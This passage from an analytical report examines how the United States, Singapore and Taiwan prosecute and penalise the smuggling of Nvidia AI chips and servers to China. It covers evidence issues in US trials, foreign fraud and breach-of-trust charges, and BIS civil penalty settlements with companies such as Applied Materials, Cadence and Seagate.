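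The documents the defence demanded had little obvious bearing on wilfulness, because Gong and Yuan could not have relied in May 2025 on private discussions they knew nothing about. The documents could have helped them only by showing that the president had already changed the rule, and prosecutors say the exports were still unlicensed and illegal at the time. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export cases at the Justice Department, told Bloomberg Tax that prosecutors might call a Commerce Department licensing officer to explain this to the jury. She also thought the president's close involvement in prosecutions could keep causing trouble for the department, even if a higher court had overturned Hoyt's order.

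Another statement by the president shows how that could happen. He said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been "completely exonerated" after a report that some of the company's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, had turned up in a Shanghai data centre. In *Before We Close the NVIDIA Case, Did Anyone Open It?*, the former prosecutor Shanlon Wu (2026) pointed out that if the government ever charged Huang, which it has not done, his lawyers would demand the findings that supposedly cleared him. If there was no investigation, they would ask where the president got his information.

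BIS announced a new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries on 16 November 2026, but it does not apply to earlier exports. The Constitution bars the government from punishing people under a rule that did not exist when they acted, so prosecutors cannot use the new rule to argue that Lui's 2024 shipments needed a licence for Malaysia. Defence lawyers may cite the rule as proof that those shipments were lawful. That would be a good argument if the servers had been meant to stay in Malaysia, but the charges allege that they were bound for China.

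Future cases involving these five countries should be easier to prove. If a server goes to an ordinary Malaysian buyer without a licence, prosecutors will no longer need to trace it to China, though they will still have to prove wilfulness. Because American-owned buyers can be exempt, some of the argument may shift from where the servers ended up to who really owns the buyer.

### Evidence the jury may not see

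EconoTimes mentioned "one decision excluding key evidence" in its December 2026 summary of five chip cases, but did not name the court, the case or the evidence. The ruling is therefore unconfirmed, and its grounds and effect are unknown. It differs from Hoyt's order in Houston, which concerned documents the defence wanted to see, not evidence prosecutors wanted to use.

Evidence from phones is an obvious target for a motion to exclude. Kelly could challenge the search of his devices at Newark airport, but winning might not help Zheng or English, because defendants can normally object only to searches that violated their own rights. Prosecutors might still be able to use Kelly's copy of the group chat against the other two.

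Defense lawyers may also try to exclude statements made to agents. Agents must give a suspect in custody the *Miranda* warnings, including the right to remain silent, before asking questions. According to Fox, agents in the Texas case gave these warnings to Engineer-1, the worker who described relabelling GPUs for Gong, and interviewed him again two months later with his lawyer present. This should make his account hard to exclude, and Gong has no right to enforce Engineer-1's *Miranda* rights in any case. Gong's lawyers can do more by attacking Engineer-1's credibility.

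In the trade-secrets case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, Judge Vince Chhabria excluded some evidence and allowed the rest. In January 2024 more than a dozen armed FBI officers came to search Ding's home. They put him in a car, removed his handcuffs and told him he was not under arrest, but he stayed there for over three hours, Courthouse News reported. Chhabria ruled that the agents had violated Ding's *Miranda* rights and excluded his statements. He allowed the evidence from Ding's phone and computers because Ding had given up his passwords voluntarily, according to MLex's *Judge suppresses statements made to FBI during interrogation of ex-Google engineer* (2025).

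A jury convicted Ding anyway, but in August 2026 Chhabria acquitted him of seven counts of economic espionage because prosecutors had not proved that he intended to benefit the Chinese government (Miller, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, 2026). His convictions for stealing trade secrets stand (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). In an earlier espionage case, a San Francisco judge cleared the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua after a non-jury trial because prosecutors had not proved that it misused data from the American company Micron (The Star, *Chinese chip maker cleared in US criminal case*, 2024).

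Export prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone stole a secret or meant to help the Chinese government. They would be wise not to promise jurors more proof than the charges require. If they repeated the FBI's statement that Lui sold servers to "the Chinese government", his lawyers could attack a claim that prosecutors did not need to make.

Translation is a smaller problem. Most of the messages in the complaint against Yuan are in Mandarin, and Fox quotes certified English translations. Defence lawyers can bring their own translator, and small differences in wording may matter. For example, when Yuan answered "Alright" to a request not to mention China, he might have been agreeing to the plan or only acknowledging the message.

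### People and records abroad

Federal courts cannot begin a criminal trial without the defendant, so Ruei-Tsang Chang's absence stops the case against him but not the one against Liaw. Liaw's lawyers would have no chance to cross-examine Chang about what he meant in his messages, but prosecutors can still use them against Liaw if they prove that both men belonged to the conspiracy and that the messages furthered it. The same rule applies to the unnamed Chinese conspirators in the Texas case.

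Cooperating witnesses can supply some of the missing evidence. The employee who gave agents the Nvidia labels from Yuan's office can describe how he received his instructions. He has no criminal record and was not helping in return for money or leniency, according to Fox, but he was seeking permanent residency in the United States, which Yuan's lawyers will no doubt ask him about.

Testimony from witnesses who live abroad is harder to get. An American court can order an American citizen abroad to return to testify, but it cannot compel a foreigner abroad, such as a Malaysian warehouse manager. Prosecutors can ask the judge to allow a recorded deposition abroad if the witness is willing and the host government agrees. The defence must normally have a chance to cross-examine, which makes the process slow and expensive. In China, a 2018 law forbids people and organisations to give evidence for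 foreign criminal cases without official approval.

Business records are easier to use than absent witnesses. Federal law lets jurors see a foreign company's routine records if a suitable employee certifies in writing that they are genuine. Prosecutors could therefore use a Malaysian carrier's air waybill to show that a server was flown on to China, without bringing anyone from the carrier to court. They must first obtain the waybill from the company or through its government. The certificate does not prove that the record's contents are true, which is a serious limitation when the alleged smugglers wrote false descriptions on their shipping papers.

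Intelligence agencies may know where servers went in China, but prosecutors cannot simply show a jury secret reports. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can let them give the defence a summary that protects the source. If the judge finds the summary unfair and the government refuses to disclose more, the judge can dismiss the charge. It is unclear whether any AI chip case depends on classified evidence. The complaints against Gong and Yuan mostly cite messages, shipping records and what agents saw in warehouses, which prosecutors can present in open court.

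## Prosecutions in Singapore and Taiwan

Police in Singapore and Taiwan can raid offices and arrest people where American agents have no authority to do so, but prosecutors there cannot charge anyone with breaking American export law. They charge people with local crimes allegedly committed to get around it, mainly lying to suppliers, forging documents and betraying an employer. Singapore and Taiwan appear to be the only places outside the United States where prosecutors have taken AI chip cases to court. No verdict appears to have been reached in either place by early December 2026.

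Suppliers ask who will use a server largely because of the American EAR, so a buyer who plans to send it to China has a reason to lie. The lie can be a crime in Singapore even if the export is not. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, states that the country does not enforce other countries' "unilateral export controls" but does not condone companies evading them through fraud.

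### The Singapore fraud case

Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). On 27 February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud. Alan Wei was chief executive of the Aperia group, made up of three related technology companies, and Aaron Woon was its head of sales. Li Ming, a Chinese citizen, allegedly controlled a fourth company, Luxuriate Your Life. In April 2026 prosecutors also charged Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer.

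*Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (Singapore Police Force, 2026) gives the clearest account of the charges. Between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Lim allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and the Taiwanese computer maker Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. Li allegedly told Super Micro that he worked for Luxuriate Your Life and that the company would keep its servers and lease them to other companies.

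The fraud charges fall under section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code, which covers dishonest or fraudulent statements connected with contracts for goods or services. Prosecutors have to prove what the buyer told the supplier, that it was false and that the buyer meant to deceive. They do not have to prove that the servers needed an American licence or went to China. This helps the prosecution a good deal because it is still unclear where the servers ended up. In July 2026, *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) described them only as "possibly embedded" with Nvidia AI chips and exported to Malaysia.

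Defence lawyers may argue that the suppliers lost nothing, since they presumably received the price they asked. That argument would probably not lead to an acquittal, because Singapore's definition of acting fraudulently includes deceiving someone to gain an advantage as well as to cause a loss. Obtaining servers that the supplier would otherwise have refused to sell is an obvious advantage.

In July 2026 prosecutors added fraud and money-laundering charges and charged the four companies. On 13 November they charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, who held senior posts at two companies that bought servers from Aperia International.

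| Defendant | Position | Charges | Alleged criminal benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Chief executive, Aperia group | Conspiracy to commit fraud; 3 counts of money laundering | About S$41 million |
| Aaron Woon | Head of sales, Aperia group | 8 counts of conspiracy to commit fraud; 1 count of money laundering | About S$1 million |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia group | Same as Woon | About S$1 million |
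| Li Ming | Controller, Luxuriate Your Life | 2 counts of fraud; fraudulent trading; abetting unauthorised access to a bank account; abetting a director's breach of duty | Not given |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director, Superphi; chief operating officer, NJ Global Financial | 41 counts of consenting to money laundering | 917 servers |

Police say Wei used about S$38 million of criminal proceeds, most of his alleged benefits, towards a bungalow worth S$55 million, which the Taipei Times (2026) converts to US$42.4 million. Police have barred the bungalow's sale and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

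The charges against Shi extend the fraud theory to later buyers. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reports that he is accused of consenting to money laundering by his two companies, which bought the 917 servers in 41 transactions. The allegedly laundered property is the servers, which police say Aperia International obtained by fraud. Police also say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe this. That is easier to prove than the knowledge American prosecutors must show, and the standard could apply to a buyer who never spoke to the original supplier. At the Earthmade case's price of about $281,000 a server, the 917 servers would be worth about $258 million, though their models are not public.

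Those sales could also help prosecutors prove the original fraud. If Aperia International sold the servers to other companies in Singapore, prosecutors could use local invoices to show that it was not the end user, without tracing anything to China. They would still need to prove that Aperia planned to resell the servers when it made its promises to the suppliers. It would be much harder for Aperia to attribute 41 resales to a change of plan than one.

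Wei, Woon, Lim and Li had not entered pleas by 1 July, according to ChinaTechNews' *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026). It is unclear whether they or Shi have done so since, or when a trial will start.

Singapore has been more willing than the United States to charge companies. AsiaOne reports that Singapore has charged six in court, including the two linked to Shi. In the American cases, prosecutors are known to have charged only one company, Hao Global.

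### The Keelung indictment

Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, made their first arrests in May 2026. Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026) called it Taiwan's first crackdown on chip smuggling. TechNews' *內鬼抓到了！涉嫌走私輝達高階 AI 晶片至中國，輝達經理羈押禁見* (2026) reported that seven people were in custody by late July, including a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office. The prosecutors indicted nine people on 24 August.

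The case concerns 130 Super Micro servers bought by a Taiwanese company, Flying Tiger Technology. The servers contain Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than any that American prosecutors named in the cases above. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), buyers of these servers had to be on an Nvidia whitelist, document the end user and promise not to resell them. For larger orders, staff from Nvidia and Super Micro also had to inspect the site.

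Flying Tiger allegedly claimed that it would install the servers in space rented from Chief Telecom, a Taiwanese data-centre operator. Prosecutors say the defendants knew that the site had too little electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers, which would need well over a megawatt. The two companies' site inspection should have revealed this, but the Nvidia manager, surnamed Chang, was one of the people responsible for it and was allegedly part of the scheme. He allegedly emailed his superiors that the checks were complete and asked them to approve the order.

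The servers were to arrive in three deliveries. Flying Tiger received two servers at first, and the head of a Super Micro distributor allegedly found it a Chinese buyer when the original customer could not pay. The second delivery contained 64 more. Of those 66 servers, 50 went to China through Indonesia and 16 went directly, according to 何 (2026), in *輝達員工涉AI晶片走私案 九人遭起訴凸顯管控挑戰*. The third delivery contained another 64, eight of which reached Chinese buyers through Japan and Hong Kong. Taiwanese customs officers stopped the other 56, which were supposedly going to a Japanese company, after noticing irregularities in the papers.

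During the second delivery, a Super Micro sales manager allegedly hinted to a colleague that he knew the servers were going to China, and the colleague agreed to buy his silence with a share of the profits, according to 王 (2026), in *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*.

Prosecutors put the illegal gain on the 74 servers at $21,205,531, or about $287,000 each. Focus Taiwan calls this "proceeds", while 王 calls it profit. Profit seems more likely, because $287,000 would be a very low selling price for a B300 server. Earthmade allegedly paid about that much for older models two years earlier.

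Prosecutors charged eight of the nine defendants with breach of trust and forgery. The eight are the Nvidia manager, two Super Micro sales managers, the distributor's chief executive, a Chief Telecom project manager, a customs broker, a trader and Flying Tiger's president. The chief executive and one of the Super Micro managers are also charged with aggravated breach of trust under the Securities and Exchange Act, along with the ninth defendant, a friend of that manager. The three are accused of diverting about NT$39 million (US$1.2 million) from the distributor, and the friend allegedly issued false invoices to hide the money.

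Taiwan's Criminal Code defines breach of trust as violating a duty to one's employer or client, for illegal gain or to do harm, and causing a loss. This fits a manager who approves a sale after faking the checks. Outsiders such as Flying Tiger's president can be guilty if they acted together with an employee who had the duty.

Loss to the employers may be the hardest element to prove. Nvidia and Super Micro made sales they would otherwise have lost, so the defence can argue that the defendants earned their employers money. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that prosecutors have pointed to increased "corporate compliance costs" and damage to Taiwan's international image. The compliance costs do fall on the companies, though they are perhaps small compared with the value of 130 servers, but harm to Taiwan's image is not a loss to either employer. Forgery is simpler to prove because whether an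 end-user document is false does not depend on who made money from it.

According to 王, prosecutors asked for five years in prison, the legal maximum, for Chang and three others, saying Chang had tried to evade responsibility. TaiwanPlus' *Nvidia Manager Among Nine Indicted Over China Chip Sales* says they sought up to six years. The longer term may reflect the securities charge, which carries a higher maximum, or several counts added together. Two defendants admitted the scheme to take money from the distributor, and prosecutors asked the court to be lenient with them. It is unclear whether a trial has begun.

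### Links to the New York case

None of the nine is a defendant in New York. 三立新聞網's *高階AI晶片外流中國！台籍資深經理被收押 輝達被爆曾求助台灣官員* identifies the Nvidia manager as 張登隆. He shares the surname Chang with Steven Chang, the Super Micro manager whom American prosecutors call a fugitive, but they are different people.

Both cases also involve allegations that staff of Super Micro's Taiwan business helped a customer get past the company's own checks, and that data-centre space was invented. *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人* (何, 2026) describes the Keelung investigation as independent but says it began after the New York indictment in March. The American case may therefore have prompted the Taiwanese one, but there is no public evidence that Flying Tiger dealt with Liaw, Sun or Company-1.

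Super Micro says it is not a target of the Taiwanese investigation, 何 reported. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

### Foreign and American charges compared

The United States, Singapore and Taiwan treat much the same conduct as a wrong against different parties. US charges under ECRA protect the government's licensing system. Prosecutors in Singapore treat the conduct as deceiving the supplier, while those in Taiwan treat it as an employee's disloyalty to an employer.

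| | United States (ECRA) | Singapore (fraud) | Taiwan (breach of trust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged victim | The public, through the licensing system | Dell, Super Micro and Asus | The defendants' employers, including Nvidia and Super Micro |
| What prosecutors must prove | An unlicensed export that needed a licence, and wilfulness | A false statement to a supplier, made dishonestly or fraudulently | Betrayal of a duty for illegal gain or to do harm, and a loss |
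| Is a Chinese destination essential? | Usually | No, though it helps show that the buyer lied | No, though it helps explain the motive |
| Maximum prison term per count | 20 years | 20 years | 5 years |

American prosecutors could use a theory like Singapore's. Wire fraud, which also carries up to 20 years, covers schemes to obtain property by lying. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that it can apply even if the defendant did not mean to cause the victim a financial loss. None of the American AI chip cases is known to include the charge, perhaps because ECRA fits the conduct more directly. Wire fraud could still help prosecutors if a jury doubted that a defendant knew the licensing rules.

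Singapore's maximum of 20 years is as high as ECRA's, so a defendant there does not necessarily face a lighter sentence. Taiwan's maximum is much lower, at five years. That might not deter someone who expects to share in $21 million, although Taiwanese courts can also confiscate criminal gains.

### People the foreign cases reach, and people they miss

Taiwan's prosecutors have charged an Nvidia employee, which American prosecutors have not done in any known case. American prosecutors could have charged him too, but the United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan, so they might have waited years for him to travel. Taiwanese officers could also stop the 56 servers, 43 per cent of the order, at the border, while American agents would have needed Taiwan's help to do so.

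The same methods do little against buyers in China. Neither Singaporean nor Taiwanese prosecutors have announced charges against the final customers. The man who allegedly controlled Flying Tiger is missing, and Keelung prosecutors had not indicted him when they announced the case.

Both foreign legal theories also depend on deceit or disloyalty. A company in Singapore might honestly tell Super Micro that it will run the servers itself, then install them in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese AI developer. It may break the new American rule if it omits this arrangement from a licence application, but it has not lied about the end user. The theories have a similar gap when a supplier knowingly sells to a smuggler, because nobody has deceived the supplier, and its staff may be doing what it wants.

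Singapore police investigating Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company, wanted to know whether servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia had gone on somewhere else, contrary to the buyers' declarations. Local evidence was not enough, so they needed records from Super Micro, but the company gave "limited cooperation", according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. Police say they asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help several times from September 2025 and received little. Limited cooperation from Super Micro would also be a problem for the fraud case against the Aperia defendants, because it is one of the suppliers they allegedly deceived and its testimony could matter.

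In February 2026 the police concluded that they lacked enough evidence against Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, over the declarations. They found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role, but issued a stern warning instead of charging her. They returned her passport, and she left Singapore the same day and is barred from returning. Six other people under investigation have not been in the country since the inquiry began.

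American officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore opened an investigation in February 2025 and says it first learned of the Americans' interest on 24 June, when BIS carried out an end-use check at the company. The two governments apparently investigated Megaspeed for about four months without sharing information.

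## Civil penalties and guilty pleas by companies

Alan Hsu's Hao Global is the only company that American prosecutors are known to have charged over AI chips, but BIS can penalise a company without going to court. Between 2023 and 2026, BIS imposed about $684 million in penalties on five large companies that had supplied Chinese customers with hard drives, chip design tools, chipmaking machines, wafers or sensors without a licence. As of early December 2026, no maker or established seller of AI chips or servers was known to have paid an American penalty over a smuggling case.

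### How BIS sets a penalty

Because BIS does not usually have to prove intent, even a sincere mistake about the law is no defence to a civil penalty.

Goods made abroad can be an exception, because some licence requirements depend on what the seller knows. BIS (2023) explained that its rule on foreign-made goods for the Chinese company Huawei applies when there is "knowledge" that a listed Huawei company is part of the deal. The EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot escape the rule simply by not asking.

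The law caps the penalty for each violation at a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum rises with inflation and was $364,992 in late 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Twice the value is then the higher limit for any transaction worth more than about $182,500. At the $281,000 price in the Earthmade case, a single server would exceed that amount, so the value of the goods will set the limit in nearly every AI server case.

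The penalty on Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chipmaking equipment, illustrates the formula. In its *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), BIS counted 56 violations involving equipment worth $126,250,150, averaging about $2.25 million per violation. At the 2024 fixed sum of $364,992 per violation, the maximum penalty would have been $20.4 million. BIS instead imposed twice the value of the equipment, $252,500,300.

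The fixed sum matters when the goods are cheap. Coastal PVA Technology, which makes brushes for cleaning silicon wafers, sold about $400,000 worth of them to two listed Chinese companies. The sales amounted to 18 violations, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026). Twice the value of the brushes would have been $800,000, but 18 fixed sums come to about $6.6 million. BIS set the penalty at $1.7 million, more than four times the brushes' value. It suspended the penalty for a year because Coastal had shown it had little ability to pay, Arnold & Porter (2026) reported.

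BIS usually settles for less than the maximum, often much less, according to Mondaq. Under its penalty guidelines, the starting figure depends on whether the case is "egregious" and whether the company reported itself. The figure is at most half the transaction value for a non-egregious violation that the company disclosed, and can be as high as the legal maximum for an egregious one that it did not disclose. BIS can then raise the figure for recklessness, managers' involvement or harm to national security. It can lower the figure for cooperation, a good compliance programme or evidence that it would probably have granted a licence.

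Settlements often require audits as well, and a company may face a denial order, which bars it from exporting. BIS normally suspends the order as long as the company pays the penalty and completes the audits. Applied Materials has to audit its China business for 2026 and 2027, and is under a suspended three-year denial order. If BIS activated the order, the company could not apply for a licence, or buy, sell or service any item covered by the EAR that had been or would be exported from the United States.

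That would be a severe punishment for Applied Materials, which earned about 90 per cent of its revenue abroad at the time of the violations. But BIS might hesitate to use it because American chipmakers also depend on the company's machines.

### Applied Materials and the Korean assembly line

The machines in this case were ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. On 25 September 2020 BIS told Applied Materials by letter that it needed a licence to send this equipment to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December.

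Applied Materials applied for licences but also moved part of the work to South Korea. Workers in Massachusetts began building the equipment for a SMIC order, then shipped it to a Korean subsidiary with nearly all the remaining parts. The subsidiary and a contractor finished and tested most of the equipment before it went to China.

The company's trade staff believed the Korean work was a "substantial transformation" that made the equipment foreign and put it outside BIS's control. That test comes from customs law and does not appear in the EAR. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff manually overrode the block if the equipment met the criteria on their checklist. BIS penalised the company even though it accepted that the staff had misunderstood the rules.

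The maximum penalty, which BIS (2026) described as its second-highest ever, is harder to explain for an honest misunderstanding. The company's conduct before and after the letter probably counted against it. It had begun discussing the Korean route in spring 2020, in case the government restricted sales to customers such as SMIC. The day after the letter arrived, a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. The company used the new process only for SMIC, and it feared losing $112–150 million in annual revenue to foreign competitors while it waited for licences. It also applied for more than 100 licences for SMIC between 2020 and 2022, so it had many chances to ask BIS whether the Korean route was legal.

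Applied Materials admitted the conduct, and the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer work there. The Justice Department and the SEC closed their own investigations without taking action, according to a Reuters report cited by 3DTested. In a criminal case, prosecutors would have struggled to prove wilfulness because the people involved thought they had found a lawful route.

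The penalty was about 1 per cent of the company's revenue in fiscal 2022, but it was equal to roughly two years of the ion-implanter sales to SMIC that the company was trying to protect.

### Cadence and the university in Changsha

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, sells the software and hardware that engineers use to design chips. Its customer in this case was the National University of Defense Technology, the Chinese military university that received Sun's diverted server in 1997. In February 2015 BIS put the university on the Entity List because it was using American parts in supercomputers believed to support simulations of nuclear explosions.

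Cadence's export control officer told staff the same day that sales to the university would need a licence. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary nevertheless kept supplying the university until 2020, using the alias Central South CAD Center for it. The Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes a May 2015 email in which the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and write the university's real name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Employees installed Cadence's hardware on the campus, and some staff involved in the sales earned commission.

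When Cadence ended that relationship in 2020, it agreed to transfer the customer's contracts to Phytium, a chip company closely linked to the university. Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium in March 2021, a month before BIS put that company on the Entity List too.

In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, even though employees of its Chinese subsidiary had hidden the real customer from Cadence's compliance staff. It also settled with BIS and admitted that employees had knowingly transferred the technology, according to BIS (2025).

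Cadence's criminal fine was based on the value of the goods rather than the profit on them. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), the two sides put the gross gain at $45.3 million and the maximum fine at twice that. Prosecutors took 20 per cent off the maximum for cooperation and remedial work, reducing the fine to $72.5 million. Cadence did not get a larger discount because it had not reported itself and had failed to volunteer some relevant messages and interviews with employees in China.

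Cadence also agreed to forfeit $45.3 million, and BIS imposed a $95 million penalty. With the fine, these come to about $213 million, but each agency gave credit for part of what Cadence paid the other. Cadence's annual report, the *FY 2025 Form 10-K*, gives the net total as $140.6 million, or 3.1 times the value of the goods. Cadence paid this in the third quarter of 2025. The fine was due at sentencing, so the judge had presumably accepted the plea by then. The plea agreement also put the company on probation for three years.

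The size of a civil penalty does not reliably show how much a company knew. BIS fined Cadence and Applied Materials about twice the value of the exports at issue, although Cadence's employees knew about the restrictions and Applied Materials' trade staff misread them. Only Cadence faced criminal punishment.

### Seagate and the smaller settlements

Seagate, a maker of hard drives, sold to Huawei openly. In August 2020 BIS extended its controls on Huawei to cover some foreign-made goods. Seagate's only two competitors stopped supplying Huawei, but in September Seagate announced that it would continue. It became Huawei's sole supplier of hard drives and gave it more than $1 billion in credit, which let Huawei buy more than it otherwise could have. In just over a year Seagate supplied 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion.

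Seagate admitted the conduct and agreed in April 2023 to pay $300 million, which BIS called the largest standalone administrative penalty in its history. This was only 27 per cent of the value of the drives and 14 per cent of the $2.2 billion that the formula would have allowed. But hard drives have fairly low profit margins, and BIS estimated that the penalty was more than twice Seagate's net profit on the sales, which implies a profit of less than $150 million.

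AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei* reported that Seagate would pay the fine in instalments of $15 million a quarter for five years. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, that is equivalent to paying about $264 million at the start. Seagate also agreed to pay $175 million to shareholders who had sued it for allegedly misrepresenting whether it could sell to Huawei, according to Law360's *Seagate Inks $175M Deal With Investors Over Illegal Sales*.

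The German manufacturer Bosch also supplied Huawei with about $72.4 million worth of sensors and software between 2020 and 2024. Bosch reported itself, and BIS (2026) set the penalty at $36.2 million, which is half the value of the goods and the guidelines' upper limit for an ordinary violation that a company has disclosed. BIS suspended about $3.6 million of the penalty because Bosch was paying that amount in profits to the Justice Department. The Department of Justice (2026) found evidence that two Bosch subsidiaries outside the United States had made the shipments, but it declined to prosecute.

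Bosch may have paid more than Seagate relative to profit. Debevoise's *Bosch Declination Offers First Look at National Security Division’s Application* (2026) gives Bosch's profit as $11.4 million, and the penalty was more than three times that. The comparison is rough because the two companies' profit figures may not measure the same thing.

GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer, paid far less for shipments that a data-entry error let through its customer screening. It sent 74 shipments of wafers to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese firm on the Entity List that a customer had chosen to package and test the chips. GlobalFoundries had reported itself, and BIS (2024) fined it only $500,000. MLex's *GlobalFoundries fined $500,000 by US export controls office* (2024) valued the shipments at $17.1 million.

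| Company and year | Goods and customer | Value of exports | Penalty | Penalty ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Hard drives for Huawei | $1.105 billion | $300 million | 0.27 |
| GlobalFoundries, 2024 | Wafers for SJ Semiconductor | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 0.03 |
| Cadence, 2025 | Chip design tools for a military university | $45.3 million | $95 million to BIS; $140.6 million in all after credits | 2.1; 3.1 in all |
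| Applied Materials, 2026 | Chipmaking equipment for SMIC | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 |
| Coastal PVA, 2026 | Wafer-cleaning brushes for SMIC companies | $400,088 | $1.7 million, suspended | 4.2 |
| Bosch, 2026 | Sensors and software for Huawei | $72.4 million | $36.2 million, part suspended | 0.50 |

None of these six settlements concerns finished AI chips. Cadence's and Applied Materials' products come closest, since engineers can use them to design or make such chips. Kharon lists two more settlements from 2026, of about $1.5 million each, with the engineering company Exyte and the health-care company Solventum, neither of which sells AI chips. Crowell & Moring (2026) pointed out that BIS charged Exyte's Chinese subsidiary with "causing" violations, so a company can be liable for an unlawful transfer even if it was not the exporter.

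### The TSMC inquiry

One known inquiry does concern an AI chip, Huawei's Ascend 910B. In autumn 2024 the research firm TechInsights took one apart and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also manufactures Nvidia's chips. It matched a chip that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025).

TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop sending China advanced chips that could be used for AI. TSMC denies having supplied Huawei after September 2020, and Sophgo denies any connection to the Huawei matter, according to heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*.

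In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more. According to Taiwan News, one of Reuters' two anonymous sources based this on the rule allowing a penalty of twice the transaction value. The chips in question would therefore have been worth at least $500 million. The $1 billion figure is an estimate of what the law would allow, and BIS is not known to have demanded it. No penalty, settlement or closure of the inquiry appears to have been made public by early December 2026.

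TSMC could argue that it had no reason to know Huawei was involved. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* reported that Huawei seems to use companies that pose as independent chip designers. BIS could answer that a chip factory has the customer's design, so it can learn more about the product than a distributor selling a boxed server can. BIS might also argue that the chip was powerful enough to need a licence for any customer in China, so whether TSMC knew about Huawei would matter less.

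### Why no seller of AI servers has paid

Hao Global has pleaded guilty, but it was the smuggler's own company. Constantin reported that Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker in the Super Micro case, pleaded guilty. That plea does not bind Super Micro. The company has received a grand jury subpoena, but no charge or penalty against it is known.

The sellers say smugglers deceived them, and Lenovo's customer has admitted deceiving Lenovo. A penalty might then only punish a victim, particularly if no reasonable check would have exposed the lie. Lenovo's sale was also domestic, so BIS could not simply treat the company as the exporter. It would have to show that Lenovo caused, assisted or knew about the illegal export.

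Deception is a weaker defence for Super Micro, which shipped servers abroad itself. Cadence's plea also shows that a company can be guilty even when employees have hidden the customer from its compliance staff. If prosecutors prove that Yih-Shyan Liaw knew the servers were going to China, Super Micro could be in a similar position, and Liaw's seat on its board would make its defence harder. The formula would allow a civil penalty of about $1 billion on the $510 million of servers that allegedly reached China in spring 2025.

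Critics of the sellers can reply that the legal requirements are too weak. Under the EAR, exporters should follow up warning signs, but they generally do not have to visit a customer or confirm that it has a data centre. A seller with a signed certificate and no obvious warning sign may have done all that the rules require. It also has a financial reason not to look further, because an extra check could end the sale and leave a record of what the seller knew.

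Under a rule BIS issued in November 2026, chip factories can no longer rely on a customer's specifications to judge how powerful a chip is, according to Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers after the rule, and the pause could affect chips for phones, televisions and cars. A similar rule for server makers could require proof that the buyer has enough electricity to run the machines. It would probably have caught some of the false buyers in the American cases, but it would also delay honest orders.

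The settlements suggest that BIS already has enough power over companies that export directly. It penalised GlobalFoundries for a data-entry error, so it would not need to prove that a server maker meant to help a smuggler. The law is weaker when the first sale is inside the United States, as it was in the Texas case. A duty to check American buyers would do more to close that gap than higher penalties.

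BIS may also need more time. Applied Materials settled about three and a half years after its last violation, and Cadence almost four and a half. At that pace, a penalty over servers shipped in spring 2025 might not come until late 2028 or 2029. Seagate settled in under 19 months, but it had publicly announced that it would keep selling to Huawei. If insiders are right that Commerce officials obstructed investigations into Nvidia chip smuggling, that could be another reason for the lack of penalties.

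## Whether a company should report its own violation

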